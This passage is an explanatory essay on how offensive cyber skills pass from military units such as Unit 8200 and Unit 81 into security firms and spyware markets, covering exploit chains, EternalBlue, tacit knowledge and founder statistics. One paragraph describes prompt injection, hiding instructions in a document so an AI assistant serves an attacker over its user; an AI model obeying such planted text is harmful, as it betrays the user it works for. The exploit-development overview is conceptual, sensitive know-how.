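# How offensive cyber expertise moves from military units into commercial markets, and what AI changes

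## What are offensive cyber skills, and who teaches them?

In an offensive cyber operation, someone breaks into a computer system without its owner's permission to copy data, watch its users or disrupt whatever it controls. Governments do this for espionage, police work and war, and some train soldiers and officials to do it. Many of these people later leave. Some found security companies, some join contractors, and a few end up selling their skills to a foreign government, so others can buy expertise that one state paid for.

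*Makings of the Market* (Roberts and Schroeder, 2023) uses the term offensive cyber capability to mean the combination of tools, vulnerabilities, and individual and organisational skills that an offensive cyber operation needs. A handful of states once developed most of it. By 2021, at least eight NATO members had a separate cyber command or service in their armed forces, according to Chatham House's *Offensive cyber operations* (2023). Buying is more widespread. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion tools or services, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process curb spyware abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026).

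### One operation from start to finish

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to read the messages on the phone of a man who arranges illegal arms deals. He ignores strange links and guards his passwords, so the simple methods fail.

The agency needs a vulnerability, a flaw in the phone's software or hardware that an attacker could use. A researcher reads through the code, which may run to millions of lines, looking for small mistakes. Say she finds one in the way the phone handles incoming pictures. Many such mistakes only make a program crash. If this one allows more, she writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the phone do something its owner did not permit. She then tests whether the exploit works every time, whether it works on more than one version of the phone, and whether a failed attempt would alert the owner. Each extra week of testing gives the manufacturer more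 time to find and fix the same flaw. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which drew on about thirty interviews with people in the industry and in government, puts the full job at six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. Those interviews ended in March 2025, and AI systems have since taken over part of the work.

A flaw that the manufacturer does not know about is called a zero-day, and so is an exploit for it, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix the flaw. Once the manufacturer issues a fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, and the exploit works only on phones whose owners have not updated them. Definitions vary slightly, which affects the statistics. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026), counts every flaw that attackers used before a public fix existed, even if the manufacturer already knew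 about it. By this definition, it found 90 zero-days in use during 2025, not including any that went undetected.

One exploit seldom gives the agency control of the whole phone. Modern phones run each app inside a walled-off area, so the picture flaw may get the agency into the messaging app and no further. The agency then needs another exploit to get out of the app, and perhaps one more to take control of the operating system. Exploits used together like this form an exploit chain, and several of the chains that researchers discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws. If the manufacturer fixes one of the flaws, the chain stops working until someone finds a replacement. An agency whose own staff cannot supply one of the exploits may go to a broker, who buys exploits from researchers and resells them. Often the buyer does not learn who found the flaw, and the finder does not learn who else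 has bought it.

Once it controls the phone, the agency installs spyware, which is software that gives remote access to a device without its user's consent, for surveillance or data extraction. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), a declaration from a conference Britain and France convened on the trade in these tools, includes in its working definition software that records calls, sound and video, tracks location, and copies or deletes files. The spyware sends what it gathers to servers the agency controls. An operator decides when to install it, what to copy and when to stop before anyone notices, and an analyst who knows the language reads the messages.

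The researcher is therefore one of several specialists involved. *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021) divides a capability into five parts: finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, building the malicious software that the exploits deliver, running the servers that control it, managing the operation, and providing training and support. A person can be excellent at one of these and useless at the others, so a company that advertises "military-trained hackers" may still lack some of these skills.

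### The schools

DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that thousands of people worldwide can do the researcher's job of finding zero-days and writing exploits for them, but that only a few hundred could learn to do it to a high standard.

Many hackers learn without any government's help, by entering capture-the-flag contests, in which teams attack practice systems, or by collecting rewards from companies for reporting flaws. In a 2024 survey by Bugcrowd, a company that runs such reward programmes, 78 per cent of the hackers had taught themselves and 58 per cent were under 25. Not all of them could do the work in the imaginary operation. A state can add practice against real targets, because it can order soldiers to break into a foreign ministry, which would be a crime for a hobbyist. Soldiers also work with colleagues who have done it before. Some of what they learn from each other is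 tacit knowledge, know-how that comes from practice and from working with skilled people and that written instructions do not fully convey.

Israel's Unit 8200, the best-known of these schools, is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. It intercepts communications and breaks into computer systems to gather information. *The Israeli Unit 8200* (Cordey, 2019), a study based on public sources, puts it at 5,000 or more people on active duty, in a country that then had about eight million inhabitants. The unit looks for candidates while they are still at school. One programme that feeds it, Magshimim, draws more than 2,000 applicants a year and gives those it accepts three years of after-school evening classes in computing. Unit 8200 usually takes only recruits who score at or above the 89th percentile on the military's psychometric test, and its own young soldiers interview candidates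 to choose their replacements.

Training then lasts about six months and covers programming, electronics, Arabic and intelligence analysis. In a typical final exercise, a team might write software to decrypt an enemy transmission, interpret it and recommend a response. The instructors are often only a few years older than the recruits. Much of this comes from press articles and interviews with veterans, who benefit from the unit's reputation, so the reported training days of 12 to 18 hours may be exaggerated. Not everyone in the unit hacks; one part of it, Hatzav, has spent its time monitoring foreign newspapers, broadcasts and social media.

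Unit 81 builds equipment, usually combined hardware and software, for Israeli soldiers in the field. Cordey counts it as part of Unit 8200 and cites an estimate that Unit 81 has about 1,000 soldiers. Each year, the Talpiot programme picks a few dozen of the country's strongest science students, puts them through a university degree in subjects such as physics and mathematics, and then places them in military research and development. They commit to about nine years in all.

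The US National Security Agency (NSA) does roughly what Unit 8200 does for Israel, but on a larger scale. Outside estimates of its staff in 2013 ranged from 35,000 to 55,000. Its Centers of Academic Excellence in Cyber Operations programme recognises university courses that teach the relevant skills. US Cyber Command is the part of the armed forces that conducts operations in cyberspace rather than collecting intelligence there, though the two jobs overlap a good deal in practice.

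GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had about 6,100 staff in 2011–12. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence supply staff to the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations and aims to reach 3,000 people. The academic Andrew Dwyer told a UK parliamentary committee that 3,000 is fewer than it sounds, because it includes administrators and people who check operations as well as exploit developers. The Australian Signals Directorate collects foreign intelligence, defends networks and carries out offensive cyber operations abroad. Britain, Australia and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with Canada and New Zealand. A company that sells to one member's government can often sell to the others.

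### Leaving at 22, or not leaving

Israel fills its units largely with conscripts. Compulsory service lasts about three years for men and two for women, but members of Unit 8200 serve around four on average. Someone who enters at 18 leaves at about 22 with experience that few people that age have, and usually without a degree or a career to give up. About a quarter of the unit's 5,000 active-duty members leave each year, or roughly 1,250 people, including translators and analysts. The unit's commanders see this turnover as an advantage because it brings in new people with new ideas.

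Those who leave do not leave entirely. Most return for up to three weeks of reserve duty a year until their early forties, and there they see the methods that their successors have developed. A 35-year-old engineer at a private company may thus have fairly recent knowledge of what a military unit can do. (How many of these veterans found companies, and why, is a question of its own.)

A career official at the NSA, GCHQ or the Australian Signals Directorate applies for the job as an adult, often after university, and has no set date to leave. Salary, pension and security clearance are all reasons to stay. Those who leave tend to be older and, unlike a 22-year-old, know who in government buys exploits and how. DeSombre Bernsen found that this knowledge is scarce, and that a firm that has not hired someone recently out of government may find it very hard to reach a buyer and has to sell through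 brokers, who add a mark-up.

The contrast is only partial. Cyber Command relies heavily on military personnel who serve fixed terms, and some Israelis stay for decades. Yair Cohen, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2001 to 2005, spent 33 years in it.

### The same skills with AI

Offensive AI security expertise is skill in using AI systems to find and exploit software flaws, and in attacking AI systems themselves. An attacker can, for example, hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read, so that the assistant acts for the attacker instead of its user. The two skills require rather different knowledge, and a person trained in a signals intelligence unit may have only the older kind, about finding and exploiting software flaws.

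An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. In the imaginary operation, an agent could search the phone's code for mistakes in the researcher's place, or test her exploit against every version of the phone overnight. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks them. Attackers have begun to use it too, and in 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

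Military training has also started to change. In late 2026, about 50 Israeli and 50 American specialists met in the United States for their eleventh joint exercise. For the first time, AI played a leading part in both the attacks and the defence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF cmndr says Israel, US joint cyber drill* (2026).

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company can watch for misuse and cut off customers when its model runs only on its own servers, but not when other people run their own copies.

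### Four ways out of a state

Offensive cyber expertise spreads when people change jobs, companies sell products, insiders steal, or tools leak. Much of the policy debate is about which of these a given rule would stop.

People who change jobs take their skills with them and can use them to make new tools for years. This is often legal, but governments have begun to treat it as a problem. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), a voluntary agreement that 27 countries had signed by mid-2026, includes a paragraph on reducing the risk that officials will use their offensive skills irresponsibly after leaving service.

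Companies that sell products let customers use a capability without teaching them to produce it. NSO Group, an Israeli firm that the Atlantic Council has studied, sells surveillance software to several governments, and customers of such a firm don't need anyone like the researcher in the imaginary operation. In 2025, for the first time since Google's researchers began keeping track, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

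An insider who steals exploits or source code copies the files and hands them to someone else. The buyer gets a finished tool and may not need to hire anyone, but must still keep it working as the target's software changes. The law on this kind of theft is clear, and the difficulty is noticing it.

A tool leaks when it reaches people whom neither its makers nor a thief chose. Somebody may publish it, or a victim may find it on a computer and take it apart. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that researchers traced to the NSA. Microsoft had already released an update that fixed the flaw used by the most dangerous exploit, but within a month attackers were using that exploit to lock more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the update.

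## How much of the skill can be written down?

Anyone could download the exploits that the Shadow Brokers published, but no one could learn from the files how the NSA had found the flaws. Whether rules about departing staff matter more than rules about stolen files depends on how much of the expertise can be written down. Sociologists and historians of science have argued over a similar question for decades, mostly about laboratories and nuclear weapons.

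The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but can't say how they do it. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, diagrams or code, then copy and send to somebody they have never met. Polanyi also had a political purpose. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, he feared state control of science and argued that officials could never possess what researchers know.

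The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists' attempts to repeat each other's experiments. In one case, Western laboratories failed for years to reproduce measurements that a Moscow team had made on sapphire crystals, and some began to doubt the Russian results. The doubts ended when Russian and Western scientists took the measurements together. Collins later distinguished know-how that nobody can articulate, such as balancing on a bicycle, from know-how that people could write down but haven't, perhaps because it is secret. Much of what a signals intelligence unit teaches is probably of the secret kind, and a veteran with time could write it down in a manual that outsiders could read.

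### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the common saying. Most of the relevant physics is public and will stay public. But if the design work also depends on tacit knowledge, and the designers retire without training anyone, that knowledge disappears. After perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent it, even with the old diagrams.

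Physicists at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos had expected an easy job. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the trouble was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi then interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the test result came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which results to trust. One designer tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Even with the right physics background, a new designer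 needed about five years to become useful.

The spread of nuclear weapons provides more evidence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain employed people who had worked at Los Alamos and took five years to copy the same bomb. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a tested bomb design, and Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to make it work.

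These timings prove less than they seem to, because most of these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is better evidence about design, since it could draw on the national stock of these materials and read the Los Alamos papers. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one left its tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately chosen a new kind of design, so these failures don't show that an existing design is hard to copy. The first test of every foreign programme seems to have worked, which is evidence against the view that the craft is very hard to acquire at a distance.

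The designers also had a motive to stress tacit knowledge, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and a craft that depends on tests is a good argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. They accept some other limits on their case, since a newcomer already knows that the bomb is possible and can learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also concede that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

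Dennis adds that skills get built into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine to do it. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it, which seems the easiest version of the argument to defend.

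Someone who copies an exploit has the exploit itself, while someone who copies a bomb design still has to build the bomb. Exploit developers can also practice far more than nuclear weapons designers, who could run few tests, because hundreds of trials can be run in a night. But what they learn can go out of date, since the software in a phone changes with every update, whereas plutonium behaves as it did in 1945.

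### The five parts of a cyber capability

DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021), in *Countering cyber proliferation*, use the same five parts as the companion primer, and the mix of copying and practice differs from part to part. (AI systems can now do some of the practised work as well, though not equally in all five.)

A finished exploit can be copied perfectly. In 2013 an intruder, probably working for a state, used a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer against visitors to a US Department of Labor web page. After the attack was discovered, other people added the exploit to ready-made kits that far less skilled attackers could use. Buchanan's *How States Drive the Diffusion of Cyber Capabilities* describes this case and cites a study which found that attackers target a flaw five times as often once it becomes public. The kits do not help anyone find the next flaw. For that, a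 researcher has to judge which part of a huge program deserves a month of reading and which crash is worth pursuing, much as a weapons designer judges which simulation to believe. Published accounts of old flaws are plentiful, yet DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that very few people could reach a high standard. This suggests that reading the accounts is not enough, though a shortage of talent would produce the same pattern.

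Malicious software is easy to copy, and a victim who finds it can take it apart. But some of it is useless against other targets. For example, the makers of Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably needed a physical test bed to fit the code to its target. Staying hidden in a network for months looks more like a craft, and for a long time only states managed it. Yet Buchanan describes criminals who learned the same patience by observing states. This counts against a strong version of the view that such skills are tacit, because this one spread without anyone teaching it.

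Command and control means the servers, web addresses and accounts through which an attacker directs the operation. An attacker can buy most of this. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, notes that one server can be enough for a simple operation, and that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US election. Practice matters when the servers must stay running for months while defenders try to trace them and shut them down.

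Operational management produces documents, but they are a poor substitute for the people who wrote them. In 2016 US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's use of the internet in Operation Glowing Symphony, and lawyers helped to write the mission checklist. Someone who stole the checklist could not learn from it how to weigh the next target or when to abandon an attempt. The British agency GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011, going deeper each time, and every stage involved deciding whether the risk was still worth taking.

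The last part, training and support, is how people pass on the tacit knowledge in the other four. Manuals and recorded lectures are easy to copy, but the weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed learned judgment by working beside senior colleagues, much like apprentices. A company that trains its customers may therefore give them a more lasting ability than one that only delivers software. DeSombre and colleagues warn that skills and training let recipients develop a capability beyond what they first received.

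### The case for people over exploits

Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, made the fullest argument of this kind in his book *No Shortcuts* (2022), which his article summarises. More than 40 states have publicly set up some form of military cyber command. Smeets thinks outsiders greatly underestimate what a working one requires, which he lists as people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. He puts people first. Besides hackers, a command needs testers, system administrators, linguists who can read what it steals, staff who choose targets and estimate the damage to bystanders, and lawyers at every stage. Sometimes it also needs a spy, such as the Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic to gather information about the centrifuges for Stuxnet.

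He thinks exploits matter less than the attention they get would suggest. He quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, who said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Publicly known flaws are often enough because repairs are slow. Makers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days to issue a fix, and their customers may take much longer to install it. In December 2016 the Russian state-backed group Sandworm blacked out parts of Ukraine with the help of an already public flaw in Siemens equipment.

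A command must also build things that never appear in an attack, such as maps of foreign networks and a cyber range (a simulated environment for training and testing tools). The security specialist Dan Geer, whom Smeets cites, thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter inside the target, and how to handle it, than to find a flaw.

Much of this describes what a careful organisation needs. A government that wants to reach one target, harm nobody else and satisfy its own courts needs the lawyers and the cyber range. One that wants to cause general damage can do without much of this support. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities*, a 2019 paper by a team of American analysts, argues that a state which buys tools can leap ahead only if it also acquires the people and processes to go with them, but it also reports an expert's warning that a cheap tool is enough for an attacker who doesn't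 care whom it hits. Smeets's argument is therefore much stronger for espionage and precise sabotage than for indiscriminate destruction.

### EternalBlue

The most dangerous of the leaked exploits, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept secret for several years. After the leak, a ransom attack called WannaCry locked large numbers of computers in May 2017. Investigators attribute it to North Korea. On 27 June another attack, NotPetya, struck Ukrainian ministries, banks and the Kyiv metro, then spread to companies abroad, including the shipping firm Maersk. Ukraine and the CIA blamed Russia. DeSombre and colleagues report that the Chinese government also reused EternalBlue.

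The attackers skipped the slowest and most skilled part of the work because someone else had found the flaw and written a reliable exploit. They still had to build a program that carried the exploit from computer to computer and did something on each one. NotPetya's makers adapted existing criminal software called Petya. They needed to know almost nothing about most victims, because the program spread to whatever it could reach.

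WannaCry's makers copied an excellent exploit but did much worse on the parts they had not copied. Their program checked for a web address that nobody owned, and when a British researcher registered it, most of the spread stopped. Estimates of the damage run as high as $4 billion, but victims paid only about $130,000 in the first month, a poor result if the aim was money.

This only partly refutes Smeets. North Korea, Russia and China all had hacking forces before 2017, so EternalBlue strengthened organisations that already existed, and the episode can't show what a beginner state would have done with it. Criminals with far fewer people also used the exploit, but often to mine cryptocurrency on strangers' computers, which takes little planning.

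In March 2016, a group that researchers link to China was already using a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA program for controlling a computer after a break-in. The Shadow Brokers didn't leak the program until a year later. The security company Symantec suggested that the group might have rebuilt it from network traffic recorded during an American attack. If so, an agency can reveal a tool by using it, but only to people skilled enough to reconstruct it.

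Microsoft issued a fix a month before the leak, so an attacker who wanted to get into one particular well-run ministry would have gained little from EternalBlue. The exploit still worked on a very large number of computers that had not been updated. NotPetya could also spread to updated computers, because it collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to reach others on the same network.

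### What each view predicts

If most of the skill is tacit, a government that buys exploits will probably have to keep buying them, because owning them does not teach it to make more. Similarly, Iraq bought furnaces, presses and other equipment for its nuclear programme from Western companies but still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff. A cyber programme that relies on foreign veterans would probably weaken when they go home, unless they have trained successors. A leaked tool is likely to do its worst damage before owners update their computers, whereas a good teacher would stay useful for decades. Limits on experts sharing their skills would therefore be valuable, as the United States judged when it funded programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their knowledge. Dennis's findings suggest that such limits would delay a determined state but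 not prevent it from learning.

If most of the skill can be written down, limits on people come too late, because one published exploit reaches more attackers than any veteran could train. Governments would do better to report flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, and to press owners to install the fixes. Buchanan recommends that, other things being equal, states that depend on computers prefer operations that others cannot easily imitate, such as those that need a test bed, an agent on site or a telephone company's help.

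The explicit view better describes finished exploits and malware, while the tacit view better describes finding new flaws and running a long operation. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports of this technology, does not follow this division. According to DeSombre and colleagues in 2021, it covered only command and control, the part that an attacker can most easily rent, and neither its then-current nor its earlier version covered operational management or training.

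## Why do so many Israeli security companies come from military units?

Israel has 597 active cybersecurity companies, up from 546 a year earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post. Most have 20 employees or fewer. Veterans of a few military units founded many of the larger companies, including Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google bought for $32 billion, the most anyone has paid for an Israeli company.

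The pattern is well established, but its cause is less clear. The army may teach its recruits something valuable, or it may select teenagers who would have succeeded anyway. Veterans also know each other, and investors like to see certain units on a CV. The cause matters to anyone who wants to limit the spread of offensive skills, because an army can restrict how recruits use what it taught them, but not how they use talent they already had.

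### From school to a first company

The army starts looking for recruits in schools several years before conscription. Cordey describes a state programme, Gvahim, that brought programming and robotics into the fourth grade at 70 schools, mostly in the wealthier centre of the country. Magshimim, an after-school programme, serves the poorer north and south and sets ten hours of homework a week. A disproportionate share of Unit 8200's recruits still comes from the Tel Aviv area and from elite high schools.

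In *Unit 81* (Shulman, 2021), Avner Paz Tzuk, who commanded the unit from 2007 to 2010, describes how conscripts are selected. About ten thousand a year meet the initial criteria, several thousand reach the screening, and several hundred enter Unit 81 or a similar unit. Examiners set a complex problem and watch how the candidate tries to solve it. If the problem involves code, they choose a programming language the candidate doesn't know, because they care more about how fast someone learns than about what that person already knows.

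Candidates who pass selection take an intensive course in offensive techniques months before they enlist. One veteran recalled a class of 17 in which the instructors discouraged students from asking each other how they had solved a problem. Unit 81 operates rather like a contractor for the intelligence agencies. Sometimes two teams get the same task and only the more dependable solution is used. The product has to work the first time, because often nobody can go back and repair it.

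Unit 81 gives soldiers responsibility early. Tal Slobodkin joined its cyber team in 1999 as the seventh member and commanded more than 50 soldiers by the time he left in 2006. Many of the unit's soldiers stay past their compulsory service, and according to Paz Tzuk most of them leave the army in their late twenties, having managed teams of several dozen people. They are older and better prepared to run a company than the typical soldier leaving Unit 8200 at 22.

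Typically, a former officer starts a company and hires people who served under him. After a few years, some of them leave to start their own companies and hire more recent veterans. Assaf Rappaport, who served in Unit 81 from 2006 to 2010, co-founded the security company Adallom in 2012 and hired another veteran of the unit, Yevgeny Dibrov, as its first employee. Microsoft bought Adallom in 2015 for $320 million. Rappaport and his partners later founded Wiz, and Dibrov co-founded Armis, both security companies. One of Armis's early employees then left to start Medigate, which protects hospital equipment. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, each large sale also leaves employees with enough money to risk starting their own companies.

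### Veterans as investors

Funding also comes from within the same circle. Rappaport invested in Armis and Dibrov invested in Wiz. Pavel Gurvich left Unit 81 in 2013 after twelve years and co-founded Guardicore, a network security company, which raised money before it had a product. Its first investors included another veteran of the unit and Ehud Barak, whom the founders knew from his time as defence minister. Slobodkin chairs Unit 81's veterans' association and manages a venture capital fund that often backs the association's members.

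Two investment firms have made this more systematic. One is Team8, whose senior figures have included Nadav Zafrir, a former commander of Unit 8200. Globes' *Team8 records exits worth $1.1b in five months* estimates that Team8 held between a quarter and a third of the shares in the companies it had just sold, and puts its latest fund at about $500 million. Team8's earlier record was mixed despite Zafrir's background, and for some years it had to sell promising companies, such as Illusive Networks and Hysolate, for modest prices.

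Successful founders are among the investors in Cyberstarts, a venture fund that invested in Wiz. One is Mickey Boodaei, who sold his security company Trusteer to IBM for over $600 million, according to Ynet's *Meet the Israeli cyber investors cashing in on Google's $32B Wiz deal*. Dibrov and his Armis co-founder Nadir Izrael were among the fund's first investors, as Globes' *Israel's new cyber generation comes of age* reports, and have also invested in Team8. Part of what Google paid for Wiz therefore goes to people who are likely to fund the next group of veterans.

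### What the founder statistics count

Ibex Investors, a venture capital fund, studied nearly 200 Israeli cybersecurity companies acquired over 15 years. It found that almost half of the founders whose companies sold for more than $100 million in the past decade had served in Unit 8200, according to CTech's *From Unit 8200 to Wiz's $32B exit* (2025). Start-ups led by the unit's veterans sold for an average of more than $317 million and a median of $200 million.

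Ibex makes money by investing in companies like these, and one of its partners told CTech that it was great to use data "to reinforce the accuracy of those gut feelings". The sample is a bigger problem than the motive, because it leaves out every company that failed or is still independent and so cannot show how often veterans succeed. Suppose that veterans of Unit 8200 start half of all Israeli security companies and that 15 per cent of companies sell for over $100 million, whoever founded them. Veterans would then account for half of the big sales without having any advantage. To rule this out, Ibex would need to know the share of veterans among all founders, including those whose companies went bankrupt.

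The published averages don't show an obvious advantage either. Companies with two founders sold for an average of $367 million and companies with three for $387 million, both more than the average for companies led by Unit 8200 veterans. The averages may not cover exactly the same deals, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

The count for Unit 81 has a different gap, because Israeli censorship rules forbid publishing how many people left the unit. Shulman's newspaper, Calcalist, found that roughly 100 people who served there between 2003 and 2010 had founded 50 companies over the following decade. Shulman writes that even MIT's graduates cannot match this ratio, but outsiders cannot calculate it. One estimate puts the unit at 1,000 soldiers. If each stayed about five years, then very roughly 1,600 people left in those eight years and about 6 per cent of them became founders. That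 would be impressive, but veterans told the newspaper that most of those who completed their service had founded a company, which is very hard to reconcile with these numbers even if the unit was half that size.

Swed and Butler (2013) make a broader claim in *Military Capital in the Israeli Hi-Tech Industry*, that military service as such prepares people for the technology industry. They use "military capital" to mean the professional training, social ties and shared codes of behaviour that soldiers take into civilian life. Their main evidence is that 90 per cent of Israeli hi-tech workers are veterans, compared with about 60 per cent of the population.

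Most of that gap comes from two groups included in the 60 per cent: Arab citizens, most of whom the army does not call up, and ultra-Orthodox Jews, many of whom have exemptions for religious study. Together they make up about 30 per cent of the population but only around 5 per cent of the industry. Swed and Butler also reproduce the army's exemption figures for people born in 1984, excluding Arab citizens. Among those not exempt on religious grounds, about 84 per cent served, men and women alike, which is not far below the industry's 90 per cent.

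Swed and Butler would reply that the absence of the two groups supports their argument, since even those with relevant degrees rarely get these jobs. Lack of military contacts may well be part of the reason, but prejudice among employers would produce the same result. Swed and Butler's figures on types of unit are stronger evidence. About 60 per cent of hi-tech workers served in combat or technological units, which take only 20 per cent of soldiers, though these units also choose their recruits most carefully.

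### Talpiot and the missing comparison

Talpiot is the military's programme for top science students. Omer Doron, a graduate of the programme, studied its alumni with Ilya Strebulaev, a Stanford professor who collects data on unicorns, which are private companies valued at over $1 billion. According to Globes' *Study: IDF Talpiot program excels in producing entrepreneurs* (2026), about 25 per cent of the graduates became entrepreneurs, and one in eight of those founded a unicorn. About 3 per cent of all graduates therefore founded a unicorn, compared with 0.6 per cent of people with a Stanford MBA.

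Unlike Ibex, Doron and Strebulaev collected information on the programme's graduates over about 50 years, so they could calculate what share became founders. The number of founders is still small. A few dozen graduates a year since the early 1980s adds up to perhaps 1,300 to 2,000 people, so 3 per cent is probably between 40 and 60 founders, three of whom founded the same company, Wiz. A few more or fewer companies would change the percentage noticeably, though hardly enough to close a fivefold gap.

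Doron and Strebulaev found that 3% of Talpiot graduates founded unicorns, but the programme's effect depends on how many of the same people would have done so after serving in an ordinary unit and going to university, which is unknown. If 0.6% would have, Talpiot multiplied their chances by five. If 3% would have, it selected them without raising their chances. Any figure in between fits the data equally well. The programme may even have lowered their chances, since it takes about nine years that they could have spent in business.

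Stanford's MBA students are not a suitable comparison group for Talpiot's graduates. Talpiot picks 17-year-olds for their ability in science, while the Stanford students are mostly in their late twenties when they start, chose a business degree, and live in another country with different investors.

Some other results suggest that b is well above 0.6. About 9 per cent of Talpiot graduates are professors at leading universities, including Harvard and Chicago, and more than 80 have reached the rank of colonel. One course is unlikely to prepare people equally well for founding companies, holding a university chair and commanding troops. More likely, the selectors find extremely able people who do well at whatever they choose, though the degree they earn on the programme must also help with some of this.

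Strebulaev has warned against inferring causes from such figures. When he found that nearly a fifth of American unicorn founders had attended Stanford, he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) that the number "will not show you causality about unicorns", because many less successful start-ups also have a Stanford co-founder.

A better study would compare the people admitted to Talpiot with the candidates rejected in its final round. Both groups passed nearly all the same tests, so a large gap between them would suggest that the programme itself made a difference. However, no fixed score separates the groups, because Danny Gold, who heads the defence ministry's research directorate, personally approves every student. Many of the rejected candidates also probably went to Unit 8200 or Unit 81, so the study would compare Talpiot with other elite units rather than with ordinary service.

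Unicorns are also too rare for a useful comparison. If 3 per cent of 300 people who narrowly got in founded one, and 1.5 per cent of 300 who narrowly missed did, that would be nine founders against four or five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Whether someone founded any company would be a better measure. If 25 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the second did so, that would be 75 founders against about 50, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

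In *Path Dependence in the Labor Market*, Bruhn, Fabian and colleagues (2025) linked the US Army's personnel records to two decades of tax data to estimate how young soldiers' first occupations affected their later careers. A similar Israeli study would need the army's selection files, which it has obvious reasons to keep secret.

University education makes the military's contribution harder to isolate. In *The academic reserve*, Baram and Ben-Israel argue that scholars have overlooked a scheme, dating from the 1950s, in which the army sends selected school leavers to earn degrees before they serve. When a buyer agreed to pay $7.75 billion for Armis, the Technion, a university in Haifa, publicised that Dibrov and Izrael had both come through its excellence programme (*Huge Pride!! Huge Exit in Israeli Cyber, by Two Faculty Alumni*, 2025). In the Ibex sample, more than 90 per cent of the chief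 executives who sold a company for over $100 million held an Israeli degree. Shulman reports that most Unit 81 founders skip university, but many of them had already studied at that level at school or in the army. The unit and the university can therefore both count the same person as a success, and neither can show that it made the difference.

Veterans' accounts of their service suggest that the units both recruit talented people and train them. Slobodkin remembers self-taught 18-year-olds who knew more than their instructors. Rappaport had no interest in computers until he joined Unit 81, where he must have learned a great deal about them, but he had already started a mathematics degree at 16.

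Polin and Ehrman (2020), in *The Curious Relationship Between Military Service and Entrepreneurial Intentions in Israel*, surveyed 500 veterans who were studying at Israeli colleges. Veterans of technological units were generally keener to start a business than veterans of combat units, and former commanders were keener than those who had never held a command. The army does not assign commands at random, so the difference between commanders and others could come from selection, from the experience of command, or from both. The survey also measured only intentions, and many students who mean to start a business never will.

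The best sign that the units teach something, rather than just selecting talented people, may come from a founder quoted by Swed and Butler. He found that veterans of technological units were an advantage when his company was small and "a liability when we became a more established, larger firm". A habit of working in small, informal teams could become a drawback as a company grew, whereas raw intelligence would not.

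### Do contacts matter?

The evidence that contacts matter is stronger, although it comes from people who were not elite recruits. The most useful Israeli study concerns the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority. Israel conscripts Druze men but not Muslim or Christian Arabs, and more than nine in ten Druze men serve, so service depends on religion and hardly at all on talent.

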